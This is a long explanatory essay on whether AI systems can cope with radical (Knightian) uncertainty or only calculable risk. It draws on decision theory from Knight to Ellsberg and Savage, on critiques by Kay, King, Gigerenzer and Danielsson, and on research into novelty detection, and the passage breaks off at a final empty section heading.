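# Can AI handle radical uncertainty, or only calculable risk?

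## Risk, uncertainty and what a predictive AI system learns

Economists and decision theorists have long distinguished uncertainty that people can calculate, such as the odds at roulette, from uncertainty that they cannot, such as the prospect of a war. AI systems that learn from data are clearly good with calculable odds. People disagree about whether these systems can also handle situations without precedent, and the answer affects which decisions people should delegate to them. A bank that lets a model set credit limits makes the same kind of decision many thousands of times and soon learns how well the model performs. A government that asks a model how to prepare for an unfamiliar kind of crisis has no such record to check. If AI can handle only calculable odds, the bank can still delegate to it but the government should be wary, whereas if AI can do more, the government would lose useful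 advice by ignoring it.

The dispute is about whether AI systems have two abilities that are easy to confuse, and a system might well have one without the other. The first is giving good odds on an event when no frequencies exist to compute them from. The second is coping with an outcome that nobody has listed.

### Risk and the uncertainty beyond it

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the American economist Frank Knight (1921) sorted judgments of probability into three kinds. Some follow from the set-up alone, such as the chance of rolling a six with a fair die. Others come from counting cases, as when an insurer works out how often buildings burn. Knight called the third kind estimates, which people make when they have no valid basis for grouping the case with others. Knight's example is a manufacturer deciding whether to expand a factory. The decision is so nearly unique that records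 of past factory expansions could not give a probability of success.

The die and the fire are cases of *risk*, in which people know the possible outcomes and either know their probabilities or can estimate them from data. A firm can pool many such hazards and treat the losses as a fixed cost. The manufacturer faces what economists now call *Knightian uncertainty*, in which people can list the outcomes but cannot justify any probabilities for them. Knight saw all gradations between cases covered by an insurer's table and judgments about unique situations. He also noticed that when there is no table of similar situations, one can collect the same person's past judgments across all sorts of situations and see how often they were right. People do roughly this today when they score forecasters, human or machine, on long lists of unrelated questions.

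John Maynard Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, gave the best-known list of examples. In Keynes's sense, roulette is not uncertain, life expectancy is slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately uncertain. He wrote "We simply do not know" about the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead, and the position of private wealth-owners in the social system of 1970. A person in 1937 could name the possible outcomes for the war, which would either come or not, and lacked only the odds, but the social system of 1970 might have taken forms that no one in 1937 could have described. An outcome that the decision-maker has not thought of, and so cannot give any probability, is an *unknown unknown*. The British economist John Kay, in *Radical uncertainty*, gives the smartphone as an example. He argues that nobody in 1976 could have speculated sensibly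 about the chance of its invention, because nobody would have understood the description.

Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, call both cases *radical uncertainty*. In *Embracing Uncertainty*, King explains that uncertainty is resolvable when one can look up the answer (Trinity College, Cambridge, dates from 1546) or represent it by a known probability distribution, as with dice. Radical uncertainty is uncertainty that neither method can remove. King's example is Covid-19. People knew that a pandemic was possible, even likely, but could not attach a probability to a contagious virus emerging from Wuhan in December 2019, and King thinks that trying to would have hindered preparation. The example is weaker than it seems, because almost any event looks unquantifiable once the description includes the city and the month. Past pandemics do provide a rough rate for "some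 serious pandemic in the next ten years".

### The view that every uncertainty has odds

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician of the 1920s, held that people do have probabilities for events without frequencies, and that their bets reveal them. Someone who is just willing to accept odds of 2 to 1 on an event believes in it to degree 1/3. These degrees of belief have to be consistent, or the bettor can be made to lose for certain. Suppose a person will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and also 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. If they buy both, they spend $1.20 and get back $1 whether or not it rains.

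The statistician Leonard Savage turned this idea into a general theory of choice in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954). If a person's preferences among actions satisfy a few consistency rules, the person chooses as if they had a probability for every state of the world and a value for every consequence, and picked the action with the highest average value. In a 1976 passage that Kay quotes, Milton Friedman drew the conclusion for economics, rejecting the distinction between risk and uncertainty. He said that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event.

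King answers that most people do not bet on most things, and are wise not to, since a stranger who proposes a bet often knows something they don't. Ken Binmore makes a related complaint in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017). He objects that the theory assumes a person who is always ready to take one side or the other of any bet, when it is hard to think of a financier who ever felt obliged to do this.

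Bayesians, who represent all uncertainty by probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in, have a good reply to this. They argue that people who decline to bet must still act. Suppose a flood wall costs $1 million and would prevent $20 million of damage. On average it pays for itself only if the chance of a flood exceeds 5 per cent. Even if a town refuses to name a figure, it acts as if the chance were above 5 per cent if it builds the wall, and below 5 per cent if it doesn't. Both founders came close to granting this. Knight wrote that a person who knows only that an urn holds red and black balls would, if forced to bet, have to treat the chances as equal, and Keynes wrote that the need to act makes us behave as though we had done the calculation.

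Still, the town's decision shows only whether it acted as if the probability were above or below 5 per cent. The theory requires that a single probability account for all of the town's decisions, which this one decision does not show.

### Ellsberg's urn

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a case where no single probability is adequate. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion you don't know. You will draw one ball at random. You first choose between bet I, which pays $100 on red, and bet II, which pays $100 on black. You then choose between bet III, which pays $100 on red or yellow, and bet IV, which pays $100 on black or yellow.

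People most often choose I over II, and IV over III. If the probability of black is p, the probability of yellow is 2/3 − p.

| Bet | Pays $100 on | Chance of winning | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | red | 1/3 | $33 | $33 |
| II | black | p | $0 | $67 |
| III | red or yellow | 1 − p | $33 | $100 |
| IV | black or yellow | 2/3 | $67 | $67 |

If you prefer I to II because you think it is more likely to win, then 1/3 is greater than p. If you prefer IV to III for the same reason, then 2/3 is greater than 1 − p, so p is greater than 1/3, which contradicts the first choice. Risk aversion does not make the two choices consistent, because every bet has the same two prizes. The choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle. Bets III and IV are I and II with $100 added on yellow, and adding the same thing to both options should not reverse the preference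 between them.

A different rule, the *worst-case rule* or maximin, yields both choices. It picks the option whose lowest expected value, over a set of admissible probabilities, is highest. Here p can lie anywhere from 0 to 2/3. The lowest expected value is $33 for bet I and $0 for bet II, so the rule picks I. It is $33 for bet III and $67 for bet IV, so the rule picks IV. Infra-Bayesianism, a recent mathematical theory of learning agents, starts from the same rule.

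The rule in Ellsberg's 1961 paper takes a weighted average of the best estimate and the worst case, with more weight on the estimate when the chooser is more confident in it. Ellsberg did not recommend using the worst case alone, because that throws away whatever evidence the chooser has. If the best estimate is equal numbers of black and yellow balls and its weight is one quarter, the four bets score about $33, $8, $42 and $67, so the chooser again picks I and IV. Ellsberg also imagines a defender of Savage objecting that this counts the bad possibilities twice, since the best estimate already includes them. The chooser answers that the estimate rests on very little evidence. It is good enough for a bet in pennies, but when more is at stake, it is reasonable to ask how badly things might go if the estimate is wrong.

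Ellsberg's evidence was informal, mostly the answers of colleagues, though some of them kept to their choices after seeing the conflict with the axioms. Savage was one of these when Ellsberg last asked. Many later experiments found the same pattern, but Binmore reports that it nearly disappears in some that gave subjects little reason to suspect the experimenter of rigging the draw, so suspicion may explain part of the effect. The example still shows that a person can act deliberately, by a rule that can be written down, without acting on any one set of odds. The Bayesian reply about the flood wall is therefore too quick. The example doesn't show whether acting this way is wise, and it doesn't bear on unknown unknowns, since everyone knows that the ball will be red, black or yellow.

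### Small worlds and large worlds

Savage's own book has a warning about outcomes that are not on the list. Savage explains the theory with an omelet. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must break the sixth into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. The sixth egg is either good or rotten, so there are three acts, two states and six consequences, and the cook can weigh them all. If the cook is unsure whether one rotten egg would spoil the other five, Savage splits the two states into four. One can list every relevant state and consequence in advance in a *small world* like this, but not in a *large world*.

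Savage wrote that it would be "utterly ridiculous" to plan one's whole life at once, with every possible state of the world in view, and that even a picnic or a game of chess is too much to plan this way. Instead, people isolate a small world and apply the theory there. Savage had no criteria for choosing these small worlds and thought the choice was a matter of judgment and experience. Binmore takes the passage as a ban on using the theory in large worlds. It can also be read more mildly, as allowing people to tackle a large problem with a well-chosen small model. On either reading, the choice is made outside the theory.

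Binmore's case against Bayesian agents in large worlds is based on the *prior*, the probabilities an agent assigns before it sees the evidence. Savage's rules make an agent's beliefs consistent but don't ensure that they are accurate, so it matters a great deal where the prior comes from. In Binmore's reconstruction of Savage, a person goes through every course that future evidence might take, asks what they would believe in each case, and adjusts the answers until they are consistent with one another. This process produces the prior. Nobody can finish it in a large world, and Binmore remarks that no one would blame Newton for failing to consider that speeds near that of light do not simply add up.

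Many Bayesians would skip the exercise, start from some reasonable prior and let the evidence correct it. There are theorems that say it will, but they assume a finite list of states with a positive probability on each. Bayes' rule shows why that matters. The probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

and if P(H) is zero, the result is zero however strong the evidence. A hypothesis that nobody has thought of is worse off still, since it does not appear in the calculation. The agent can reserve, say, 5 per cent for "something else". That keeps the arithmetic honest, but to choose an action in Savage's theory one has to know what the action leads to in each state, and nobody can say what it leads to in "something else". Binmore has no quarrel with priors that have worked well on similar problems before. The objection is to treating the method as the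 whole of rationality when the list itself may be wrong.

### How a predictive model learns

Most AI systems in use learn from examples rather than starting with a list of states and a carefully argued prior. Savage's problem still applies to them. The book chapter *Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* raises it for any decision-maker that has to generalise from observations, such as an animal that uses past finds to infer where food tends to be.

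To build a predictive model, engineers collect examples that pair an input with an outcome, for instance a loan application and whether the borrower repaid. They choose a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which turns an input into a prediction. They also choose a measure of error. For n examples, the quantity to bring down is

average error = (1/n) × [error on example 1 + … + error on example n]

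A computer works out which small change to each parameter would lower this average, makes the changes, and repeats this many times. The engineers then check the model on examples that they held back from training. If future applicants resemble past ones, the model's error on those examples is a good guide to its error in use. That assumption is the weak point, and Knight had already explained why. Confidence that past proportions will hold is a judgment that no amount of counting can provide.

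*Distribution shift* is a change between the data a system learned from and the situations it meets in use. In an invented example, 95 per cent of a lender's past applicants had steady jobs, and its model misjudged 2 per cent of them. The other 5 per cent were self-employed, and it misjudged 40 per cent of them. The overall error is only 3.9 per cent, but if the self-employed come to make up half of the applicants, it rises to 21 per cent with no change in the model. This is a mild case, because the data contained both groups. A new bankruptcy law might change who repays, or applicants of a kind absent from the data might appear. The model may do well on such unfamiliar cases, but its low average error is no reason to expect that, because they contributed nothing to the average. Many different functions fit the same examples equally well but disagree on other cases. Which one a model learns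 depends on its design and training procedure, which partly serve the role that a prior has in Bayesian inference.

A language model is a predictive model whose examples are passages of text. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every item in a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments. Its error at each step is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the item that came next. The error is about 0.7 if that probability was one half, and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Developers usually then train the model further on human ratings of its answers and on tasks whose results a computer can check.

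It is fairly clear when a loan case lies outside the training data, but this is not clear with text, because the training text includes histories of wars, case notes, proofs, and many arguments about things that had never happened before. A model can lower its error on worked sums by storing common answers or by learning a procedure for addition. Only the procedure helps with numbers that are not in the text, but both lower the average error, so the training objective alone does not determine which the model learns. Users can also give the model new facts when they ask a question. An unprecedented event may then be new as a whole but familiar in most of its parts, and people have to test the model to find out how well it can apply what it learned to that event.

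The vocabulary of such a model is a small world in Savage's sense, because it lists every possible next item. The model can still describe outcomes that nobody has listed, by combining familiar words in new ways. However, its probabilities for words are not necessarily good estimates of the probabilities of events. A model that gives the word "war" a probability of 0.2 has predicted how a passage continues. Whether 0.2 is also a reasonable estimate of the chance of war depends on how closely the passage and the training text reflect the world, which the training error does not measure.

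## The case that AI can handle only calculable risk

The fullest recent argument against putting odds on everything is in Kay and King's economics book *Radical Uncertainty*, published in March 2020, more than two years before chatbots became popular. They argue that most important decisions fall between games of chance and the unimaginable, where people know something about what might happen but not enough to give it odds. Other economists and psychologists have since made the argument about AI directly.

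### Puzzles and mysteries

Kay and King separate puzzles from mysteries, a distinction the American intelligence analyst Gregory Treverton drew in his Smithsonian Magazine article *Risks and Riddles*. A puzzle has an answer, even if you can't find it, while a mystery has no definite answer yet because many factors, some of them unknown, will interact to determine the outcome.

Kay and King advise anyone facing a mystery to begin with the strategy scholar Richard Rumelt's question, "What is going on here?" People answer it with a story rather than a number. From that story they form a "reference narrative", an account of how they realistically expect things to go, and then look for a plan that would still work if the story turned out wrong. A couple saving for retirement might expect to work until 67 and own their house by then. They can't work out the odds of this, but they can check whether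 they would cope if one of them lost a job at 55.

The book's main example is the raid that killed Osama bin Laden. After the intelligence failures over Iraq, US agencies had to express their confidence as probabilities. *The Point Of Probabilities*, an extract from the book, describes how President Obama received such estimates in 2011 when deciding whether to send commandos to a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The leader of the CIA team was 95 per cent certain that bin Laden was there. Most advisers said about 80 per cent, and a few said 40 or even 30. Obama called it "a flip of the coin" and later complained of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". Kay and King think he meant that he had to decide without knowing. In *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) interpret him as settling on odds of about fifty-fifty. They think advisers should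 reduce such a range to one estimate and say how much new information might change it.

As with the town's flood wall, the decision depends on a break-even chance, which neither account gives. If the raid was worth ordering at any chance above 25 per cent, even the most doubtful adviser's estimate was high enough to justify it, and the disagreement didn't matter. Obama could not have checked that without using numbers. Besides, the advisers' percentages were about whether bin Laden was in the house, which was a puzzle with a yes-or-no answer. They didn't cover the mystery, which was what would follow a raid.

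The book was prescient about Covid-19. Simon Kuper, reviewing it in the New Statesman in April 2020, quotes its warning that we must expect an epidemic from "a virus which does not yet exist". Kuper imagines an analyst who dismisses the danger as negligible because the West had seen nothing on the scale of the Spanish flu for a century. But that record implies roughly a 10 per cent chance per decade, which would justify a good deal of preparation. The analyst's mistake was to misjudge the probability, rather than to rely on one. King gives a stronger example of false precision. Britain's Covid-19 Inquiry stated that an earlier lockdown would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48 per cent, or about 23,000. King objects that such a figure depends on the fatality rate and on how people would have behaved, which no scientific law determines.

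Kay and King claim less about computers than some readers suggest. They write that people are "not defective versions of computers", and that few real problems resemble the mathematical puzzles at which computers beat us. The newsletter Equity Mates (2021) quotes the second remark and adds that human minds will always be better suited to radical uncertainty, however powerful AI becomes. Frommelt (2023), in *Book Review*, likewise presents Kay and King's book as a case for human judgment over AI. Another reviewer, Brian Easton, is more careful. He notes that they wrote the book before chatbots were prominent, claims no expertise on chatbots, and only infers that radical uncertainty must limit what they can do.

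The inference has become harder to draw. Smith (2016), in *Idealizations of Uncertainty, and Lessons from Artificial Intelligence*, could still describe AI as dependent on a complete list of future possibilities, which it searched by rigorous computation. That description fits a chess program, but a language model can answer "What is going on here?" with a story and suggest ways the story might fail. Telling stories therefore no longer separates people from AI. Kay and King's doubts about odds still apply to AI, because a probability from a model is no better justified than one from an adviser.

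### The stable-world principle

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that complex algorithms work best in stable, well-defined situations with plenty of data, such as chess, while simple rules often predict better in changing situations. He calls this the stable-world principle. His best-known evidence, presented in the 2021 lecture *Psychological AI*, is a comparison of a simple rule with Google Flu Trends.

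Google launched Google Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate, from people's searches, the share of visits to American doctors that were for flu. Its engineers analysed some 50 million search terms, trained the model on data from 2003 to 2007 and tested it on data from 2007 to 2008. The first version used 45 variables. After it failed to predict the swine flu outbreak of 2009, the engineers raised the number to 160. In the *International Journal of Forecasting*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek, Buckmann and Gigerenzer compared the service with a rule that uses a single data point, the most recent known share of flu visits, as the forecast for this week. From 2007 to 2015, the rule was wrong by 0.20 percentage points on average and Google Flu Trends by 0.38.

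It seems odd that throwing away data should help. The reason is that a model's expected squared error has separate parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far a model's predictions are off on average, over all the samples of data it might have learned from. Variance is how much the predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is what no model could predict. Suppose a simple rule is always 1 point too low, so its bias is 1 and its variance is 0. A flexible model is right on average, but its predictions typically miss by 2 points in either direction, depending on the sample, so its variance is 4. Leaving noise aside, the rule's average squared error is 1 and the model's is 4. Variance is roughly inversely proportional to the amount of data, so sixteen times as much data would cut the model's error to 0.25, well below the rule's. But under distribution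 shift, old records describe conditions that no longer hold, and adding more of them doesn't help.

Gigerenzer reports similar results in other areas. Some shops classify a customer as inactive after nine months without a purchase, and such simple rules did better on average than machine-learning algorithms across 60 studies.

The flu result is weaker evidence against AI than it looks. Google Flu Trends did not use the latest figure from doctors, which was the only information the rival rule had. In *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), Lazer and colleagues found that combining the search data with recent official figures worked better than using either alone. ARGO, a later model that Yang, Santillana and Kou published in 2015, also combined them and beat the rule of repeating the last observation. The flu case supports using recent data when things are changing, which a complex model can also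 do. Gigerenzer extends the principle to language models in El Podcast's *Why AI Still Loses to Humans*, saying that AI "works well where tomorrow is like yesterday". A search-term model that Google retired in 2015 is poor evidence for that claim, though the claim may be right. Users can give a current model this week's figures and tell it that a new virus is spreading.

### Financial crises

Finance is a harder case, because the useful data may not exist until the crisis has begun. Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada make this argument in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023), which distinguishes the everyday supervision of banks from the prevention of crises. They expect AI to do well at everyday supervision, which includes catching fraud, because data is ample, the rules are fairly fixed and mistakes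 do little harm. Systemic crises are rare. A typical member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has one about once every 43 years.

The details of each crisis are also new, although the same weaknesses lie behind all of them: heavy borrowing, a rush for safe assets under stress, and a system so opaque that nobody knows whom to trust. In 2008 the main channel was subprime mortgages that banks had packaged into complicated securities, and regulators learned only afterwards which data would have revealed the danger. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, add that nobody knows how future politicians and regulators will react to a crisis, including the politicians and regulators themselves. Those reactions are in no dataset, so no neural network can learn them.

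This last step is too strong. A model can't copy a reaction that has never happened, but it might still predict one from how officials have behaved under pressure, as people try to do. It can also learn from the recurring weaknesses. Danielsson and Uthemann cite evidence that machine learning can improve crisis prediction, though they doubt that this extends to unprecedented crises. In *Answering the Queen* (2021), which they cite, Fouliard and colleagues predicted systemic crises twelve quarters ahead, in most cases with few false alarms, on data not yet used to train the method.

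Danielsson and Uthemann's other argument is about how people come to trust AI, and it does not depend on whether AI can ever predict a crisis. In normal times, a bank gives an AI system simple tasks, sees that it does them well, and hands over more important ones. The system is least reliable in a crisis, when its decisions matter most, and by then the bank depends on it. They call this *wrong-way risk*. In the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, Danielsson (2026) suggests that a financial institution pursues profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and survival on the remaining one. A trading system that earned $1 million on each of the 999 days and lost $2 billion on the last would have a perfect record when reviewed at any time before the last day. Over the full 1,000 days, it would be right 99.9 per cent of the time and lose about $1 billion.

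Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, describes how such a record might arise. Engineers train a trading system to earn high returns for the risk it takes, using data from a decades-long fall in interest rates. Long-dated bonds gain value when rates fall. A bond portfolio that gains about 10 per cent when rates drop by one percentage point loses about as much when they rise by one. Because holding long-dated bonds earned good returns throughout the training data, the system may have learned to hold them as a goal in itself. When rates rise, it still trades competently, but it keeps holding the bonds and loses money.

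Brunnermeier uses this hypothetical case to show how a system can learn the wrong objective. Everyone knows that interest rates can rise, and data from the 1970s would have shown the system what happens when they do, so the case does not involve radical uncertainty. People make the same mistake. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after its managers had put much of the depositors' money into long-dated bonds before rates rose.

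### Prediction and judgment

Even if AI could always supply accurate probabilities, they would not be enough to make a decision. Three economists at the University of Toronto, Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, built their book *Prediction Machines* (2018) on this point. They treat AI as a technology that lowers the cost of prediction, and they expect judgment to become more valuable as that cost falls. They define judgment as deciding what each outcome is worth.

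Suppose a patient has a lump in one hand, and a surgeon can remove it now or wait. The numbers below show how bad each result would be for this patient.

| | Lump is cancer | Lump is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Operate now | −1 | −1 |
| Wait | −20 | 0 |

Suppose a model estimates a patient's chance of cancer at 10 per cent. If waiting has an expected value of −2 and operating −1, the patient should have the operation. For a violinist, who could lose a career to a damaged nerve, operating might count as −3, so the violinist should wait even though the prediction is the same.

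Judgment matters even more when the evidence doesn't justify a single probability. If it supports only a range from 2 to 15 per cent, the expected value of waiting is between −0.4 and −3, and for the first patient operating is better at one end of the range and worse at the other. In the economist Truman Bewley's theory, a person ranks one option above another only if it is better under every probability the evidence allows, so here the patient has no ranking. Under the worst-case rule the patient would have the operation, but adopting that rule is itself a choice about how cautious to be. MacLeod (2025), in *The Economics of Professional Decision-Making*, uses Bewley's theory to argue that doctors and judges need human values to make decisions under Knightian uncertainty, and that some AI tools need to include those values explicitly.

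This is a good reason to ask the patient, but it doesn't show that AI is confined to calculable risk. A model can ask about the violin too, or learn from many earlier patients what people with different lives tend to prefer. If nobody has listed an outcome, nobody has judged its worth either, so people have no ready-made values to apply to it.

### Knowledge that nobody has collected

An older argument holds that much of the knowledge an economy runs on could never be put into a dataset. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek wrote that this knowledge is scattered among millions of people, such as a shipper who knows which steamers are about to sail half empty. Prices let people act on knowledge they don't have. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it without having to learn why. Some of this knowledge is tacit, meaning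 that people can use it but cannot put it into words. Hayek later described competition as a procedure for discovering facts that nobody would otherwise know. For instance, people find out what they will pay for a new product only when somebody offers it for sale.

Hayek was arguing against central planning, and some of his opponents thought computers would settle the matter. In 1967 the Polish economist Oskar Lange wrote that a computer could solve the equations of a whole economy in less than a second. Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski, in *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019), point out that giant retailers already plan on the scale of a national economy. Those who think AI revives planning can add that machines now collect scattered facts from phones, tills and sensors as they arise. They also have a good answer on tacit knowledge, because models can learn skills from examples,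 including skills nobody can write down, such as recognising a face.

Trading creates some economic knowledge. A retailer's sales records exist because customers chose among rival goods at real prices, and a planner who abolished the market would get no new records of this kind. This limits any central planner, human or machine, but it doesn't prevent an AI system from running a business, trying out products and learning from what sells.

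Management scholars have continued the debate over new ventures, which are close to Knight's example of the manufacturer. In *Are the Futures Computable?*, Townsend and colleagues argued that AI cannot eliminate Knightian uncertainty, partly because people create new things and competitors respond to one another. Suppose a model predicts a profitable shortage of charging stations in a town. If ten firms see the forecast and all build, the shortage and the profit disappear. Ramoglou, Schaefer and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence forces us to rethink Knightian uncertainty*, replied that the concept itself needs another look. There is some reason to think so, because a better forecaster can reduce an entrepreneur's uncertainty when its only source is evidence that is scattered or hard to analyse. But if the uncertainty comes from choices that other people have not made yet, a better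 forecaster can reduce it only by predicting what they will do.

### The comparison with people

The strongest reply to this case is that people missed these crises too. Kuper reports that the International Monetary Fund's spring outlook predicted none of 207 recessions up to 2016. In 2003 the economist Robert Lucas said the problem of preventing depressions had been solved "for all practical purposes". Five years later, central banks discovered that their forecasting models had left out the financial system. Kuper attributes these failures to models, but people chose the models and believed them. Kuper also doubts Kay and King's claim that humans excel at open-ended mysteries, because people often respond to them with conspiracy theories and scapegoats.

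Danielsson largely grants the point. He and Uthemann call it almost axiomatic that crises surprise the authorities, who would otherwise have prevented them. This is as true of human supervisors as of AI, and it leaves out every crisis that someone foresaw and prevented. In PKU Financial Review's *Can AI provide definitive answers amid the challenges of uncertainty?* (2026), Danielsson says that current AI cannot cope with unknown unknowns and has "no ability to do better than humans here". He adds that an AI that surpassed humanity could of course deal with them. So he claims only that today's AI does no better than people in a crisis, which is much weaker than claiming that it does worse.

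Anyone who argues for keeping such decisions in human hands has to show that people do better in the same situations. People sometimes do well. Kuper's example is President Kennedy, who invited criticism of his plans during the Cuban missile crisis, kept the worst case in mind and left the Soviet leader a way out. Yet a year earlier Kennedy had approved the disastrous Bay of Pigs invasion, after meetings in which officials were afraid to voice their doubts. Anecdotes like these can't establish how well people do on average. Forecasting contests directly compare how well people and AI estimate odds, but not how well they deal with outcomes that nobody has listed.

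People differ from one another, an advantage that a contest between individual forecasters would miss. When some investors panic, others buy. Danielsson expects most banks and regulators to end up using the same few AI models, which would tend to detect the same dangers and sell at the same time. The financial system could then become more fragile, even if each model made better judgments than the person it replaced.

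AI can also be useful without making the decision. The management scholars Weiser and von Krogh argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Radical Uncertainty* (2023) that it can support people who decide under radical uncertainty. A government preparing for an unfamiliar kind of crisis could ask a model how its plan might fail and add the answers to its officials' list. The combined list would still be incomplete, but longer than either one. The gain would be smaller if the officials had already used the same model to draw up their list.

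## The case that AI needs methods built for the unknown

Some researchers agree that today's AI copes badly with unprecedented situations but blame the way people build it. Animals often survive even though they have no probabilities for most of what happens to them, so nothing seems to rule out a machine that does the same. These researchers disagree about what is missing, and their proposals range from copying evolution to replacing single probabilities with sets of probabilities.

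### What reinforcement learning leaves out

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts itself to earn more. Engineers use it to train robots and game-playing programs, and in the later stages of training chatbots. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) argues that the mathematics of reinforcement learning does not allow for a future that differs in kind from the past. The paper uses "Knightian uncertainty" to mean roughly unknown unknowns, rather than known outcomes whose odds are unknown.

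The usual aim is to maximise the average value of

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where the Rs are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99, a loss of $1 million a thousand steps ahead counts for only about $43 now, so the system has almost no reason to avoid it.

Engineers also tend to assume that the world stays as it was in training. They divide experience into separate episodes, so a robot that wears out its motors to finish faster gets no penalty for the wear in later episodes. They usually train and test one copy of a system, but a company may put hundreds of copies on the road, and all may fail in the same rare weather on the same day.

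Engineers can relax any of these assumptions, for instance by raising γ or randomly varying the training worlds. Lehman and colleagues object that somebody still has to specify in advance what might vary. Adding noise to a simulated camera prepares a car for a dirty lens, but not for a type of vehicle that nobody has built yet. They doubt that a network will generalise well enough to handle what nobody anticipated. Suppose a network has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by the size and thickness of the cap. It will classify a new species that resembles the edible ones as edible, but a sensible forager would leave the mushroom alone because it is new and a mistake could be fatal.

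Lehman and colleagues cite evolution as evidence that better methods are possible. Zebra mussels travelled from Europe to North America's Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks and thrived in waters where their ancestors had never lived. In their account, evolution keeps producing varied organisms, each a kind of bet on how to survive, and every new adaptation creates problems for other species. Lineages that can't cope die out, and this testing has no set end. Mutation can also change anything about an organism, including how it learns. Engineers could similarly train many different solutions to the same task and discard those that fail on unusual cases.

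The mussels are a selective example, because nobody notices the species that died in the ballast tanks. Evolution as a whole is robust partly because it can continue even when most lineages die out, but a government facing a crisis can't accept failure on that scale. A variety of systems would still help with Danielsson's worry that banks will all rely on the same few models.

An obvious objection is that chatbots built on large pretrained models handle many requests that nobody foresaw, which is puzzling if the mathematics is so limiting. Lehman and colleagues reply that the internet covers so much that most requests fall between familiar ones, and that models fail where the coverage runs out, as when someone invents a new trick for getting a model to break its rules. They concede that models have read about unknown unknowns and that reasoning may help, but they doubt this is enough.

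This reply is hard to test, since one can attribute any success to coverage and any failure to the blind spot. It is also weaker than it seems, because what a training process rewards does not determine what the trained system will be able to do. Evolution selected our ancestors only for leaving descendants, yet people can plan for dangers that none of those ancestors faced.

### Noticing that something is new

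A more modest goal is a system that notices when a problem is beyond its competence. In *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich separates known unknowns, which a computer can reason about explicitly, from unknown unknowns, which its model of the world does not capture. For known unknowns, engineers can use robust optimisation, which picks the design that does best under the worst conditions in a stated range. They can also use a risk-sensitive objective, which gives bad outcomes extra weight.

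A trading system might earn $1 million on each of 999 days and lose $2 billion on the 1,000th. A risk-sensitive engineer might look at its average result on the worst 1 per cent of days. Over all 1,000 days, that average is a loss of about $199 million, which is a clear warning. Over the first 999 days, it is a gain of $1 million, because the data contain no losing day.

For unknown unknowns, Dietterich recommends methods that can reveal when the model no longer fits. One is an anomaly detector, which measures how much a new input differs from the training data. Another is an ensemble, a group of models trained separately for the same task. If the models give different answers for a case, the case may be unfamiliar, and the system can pass it to a person.

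Even a classifier that is accurate on familiar things can struggle to detect unfamiliar ones. *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) describes a classifier that identified freshwater insects from photographs to help people judge the health of streams. It was about 90 per cent accurate on the 54 kinds it had learned, but the United States has about 1,200 species, and nets also bring up leaves and rubbish. When the team set the detector for unfamiliar specimens so that its two error rates were equal, it missed about 20 per cent of unfamiliar specimens and rejected about 20 per cent of familiar ones, which made the classifier unusable.

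Later detectors did better, but by less than one would hope. In one test, researchers trained a network on 80 categories of picture and then mixed in 20 new ones. They scored each detector by the chance that it would rank a random picture from a new category as stranger than a random one from a familiar category, so guessing scores 0.5. Two standard methods of finding outliers among the network's internal features scored 0.51 and 0.44. The best method scored 0.72. It uses the highest raw score that the network gives to any category, and treats a low one as a sign of novelty. With better training, it scored between 0.73 and 0.91 on a range of tests.

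The raw scores are more useful here than the probabilities. A classifier turns its scores s₁, s₂, … into probabilities with the formula

P(category k) = exp(s_k) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …]

Suppose an image classifier knows only elephants and horses. A clear photograph of an elephant scores 10 for elephant and 4 for horse, which gives elephant a probability of 99.8 per cent. A photograph of an unfamiliar animal scores 4 for elephant and 0 for horse. The elephant score is much lower, but the probability of elephant is still 98.2 per cent, because the formula that converts scores into probabilities divides 100 per cent among the known categories and depends only on the differences between their scores. The classifier can therefore be confidently wrong about something new. *Learning and the Unknown*, a survey of the field, makes the general point that a learning system will not necessarily assign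 high uncertainty to unknown inputs.

Dietterich's explanation of the raw-score method also shows the method's limits. The network detects when familiar features are missing, but not when new ones are present. An elephant with wings still has all the features the network uses to recognize an elephant, so the method treats it as an ordinary one. All the networks in an ensemble could make the same mistake.

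Dietterich thinks that large models trained on very broad data are much better at recognizing new things, because they can represent nearly everything that people already know about. Even if one-wheeled electric skateboards were missing from its training data, such a model should have the features needed to tell one apart from other things. But a system that detects something new must still work out how to respond, and Dietterich wrote in 2024 that only people were detecting and compensating for disturbances to the larger systems in which AI operates.

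### Causes and correlations

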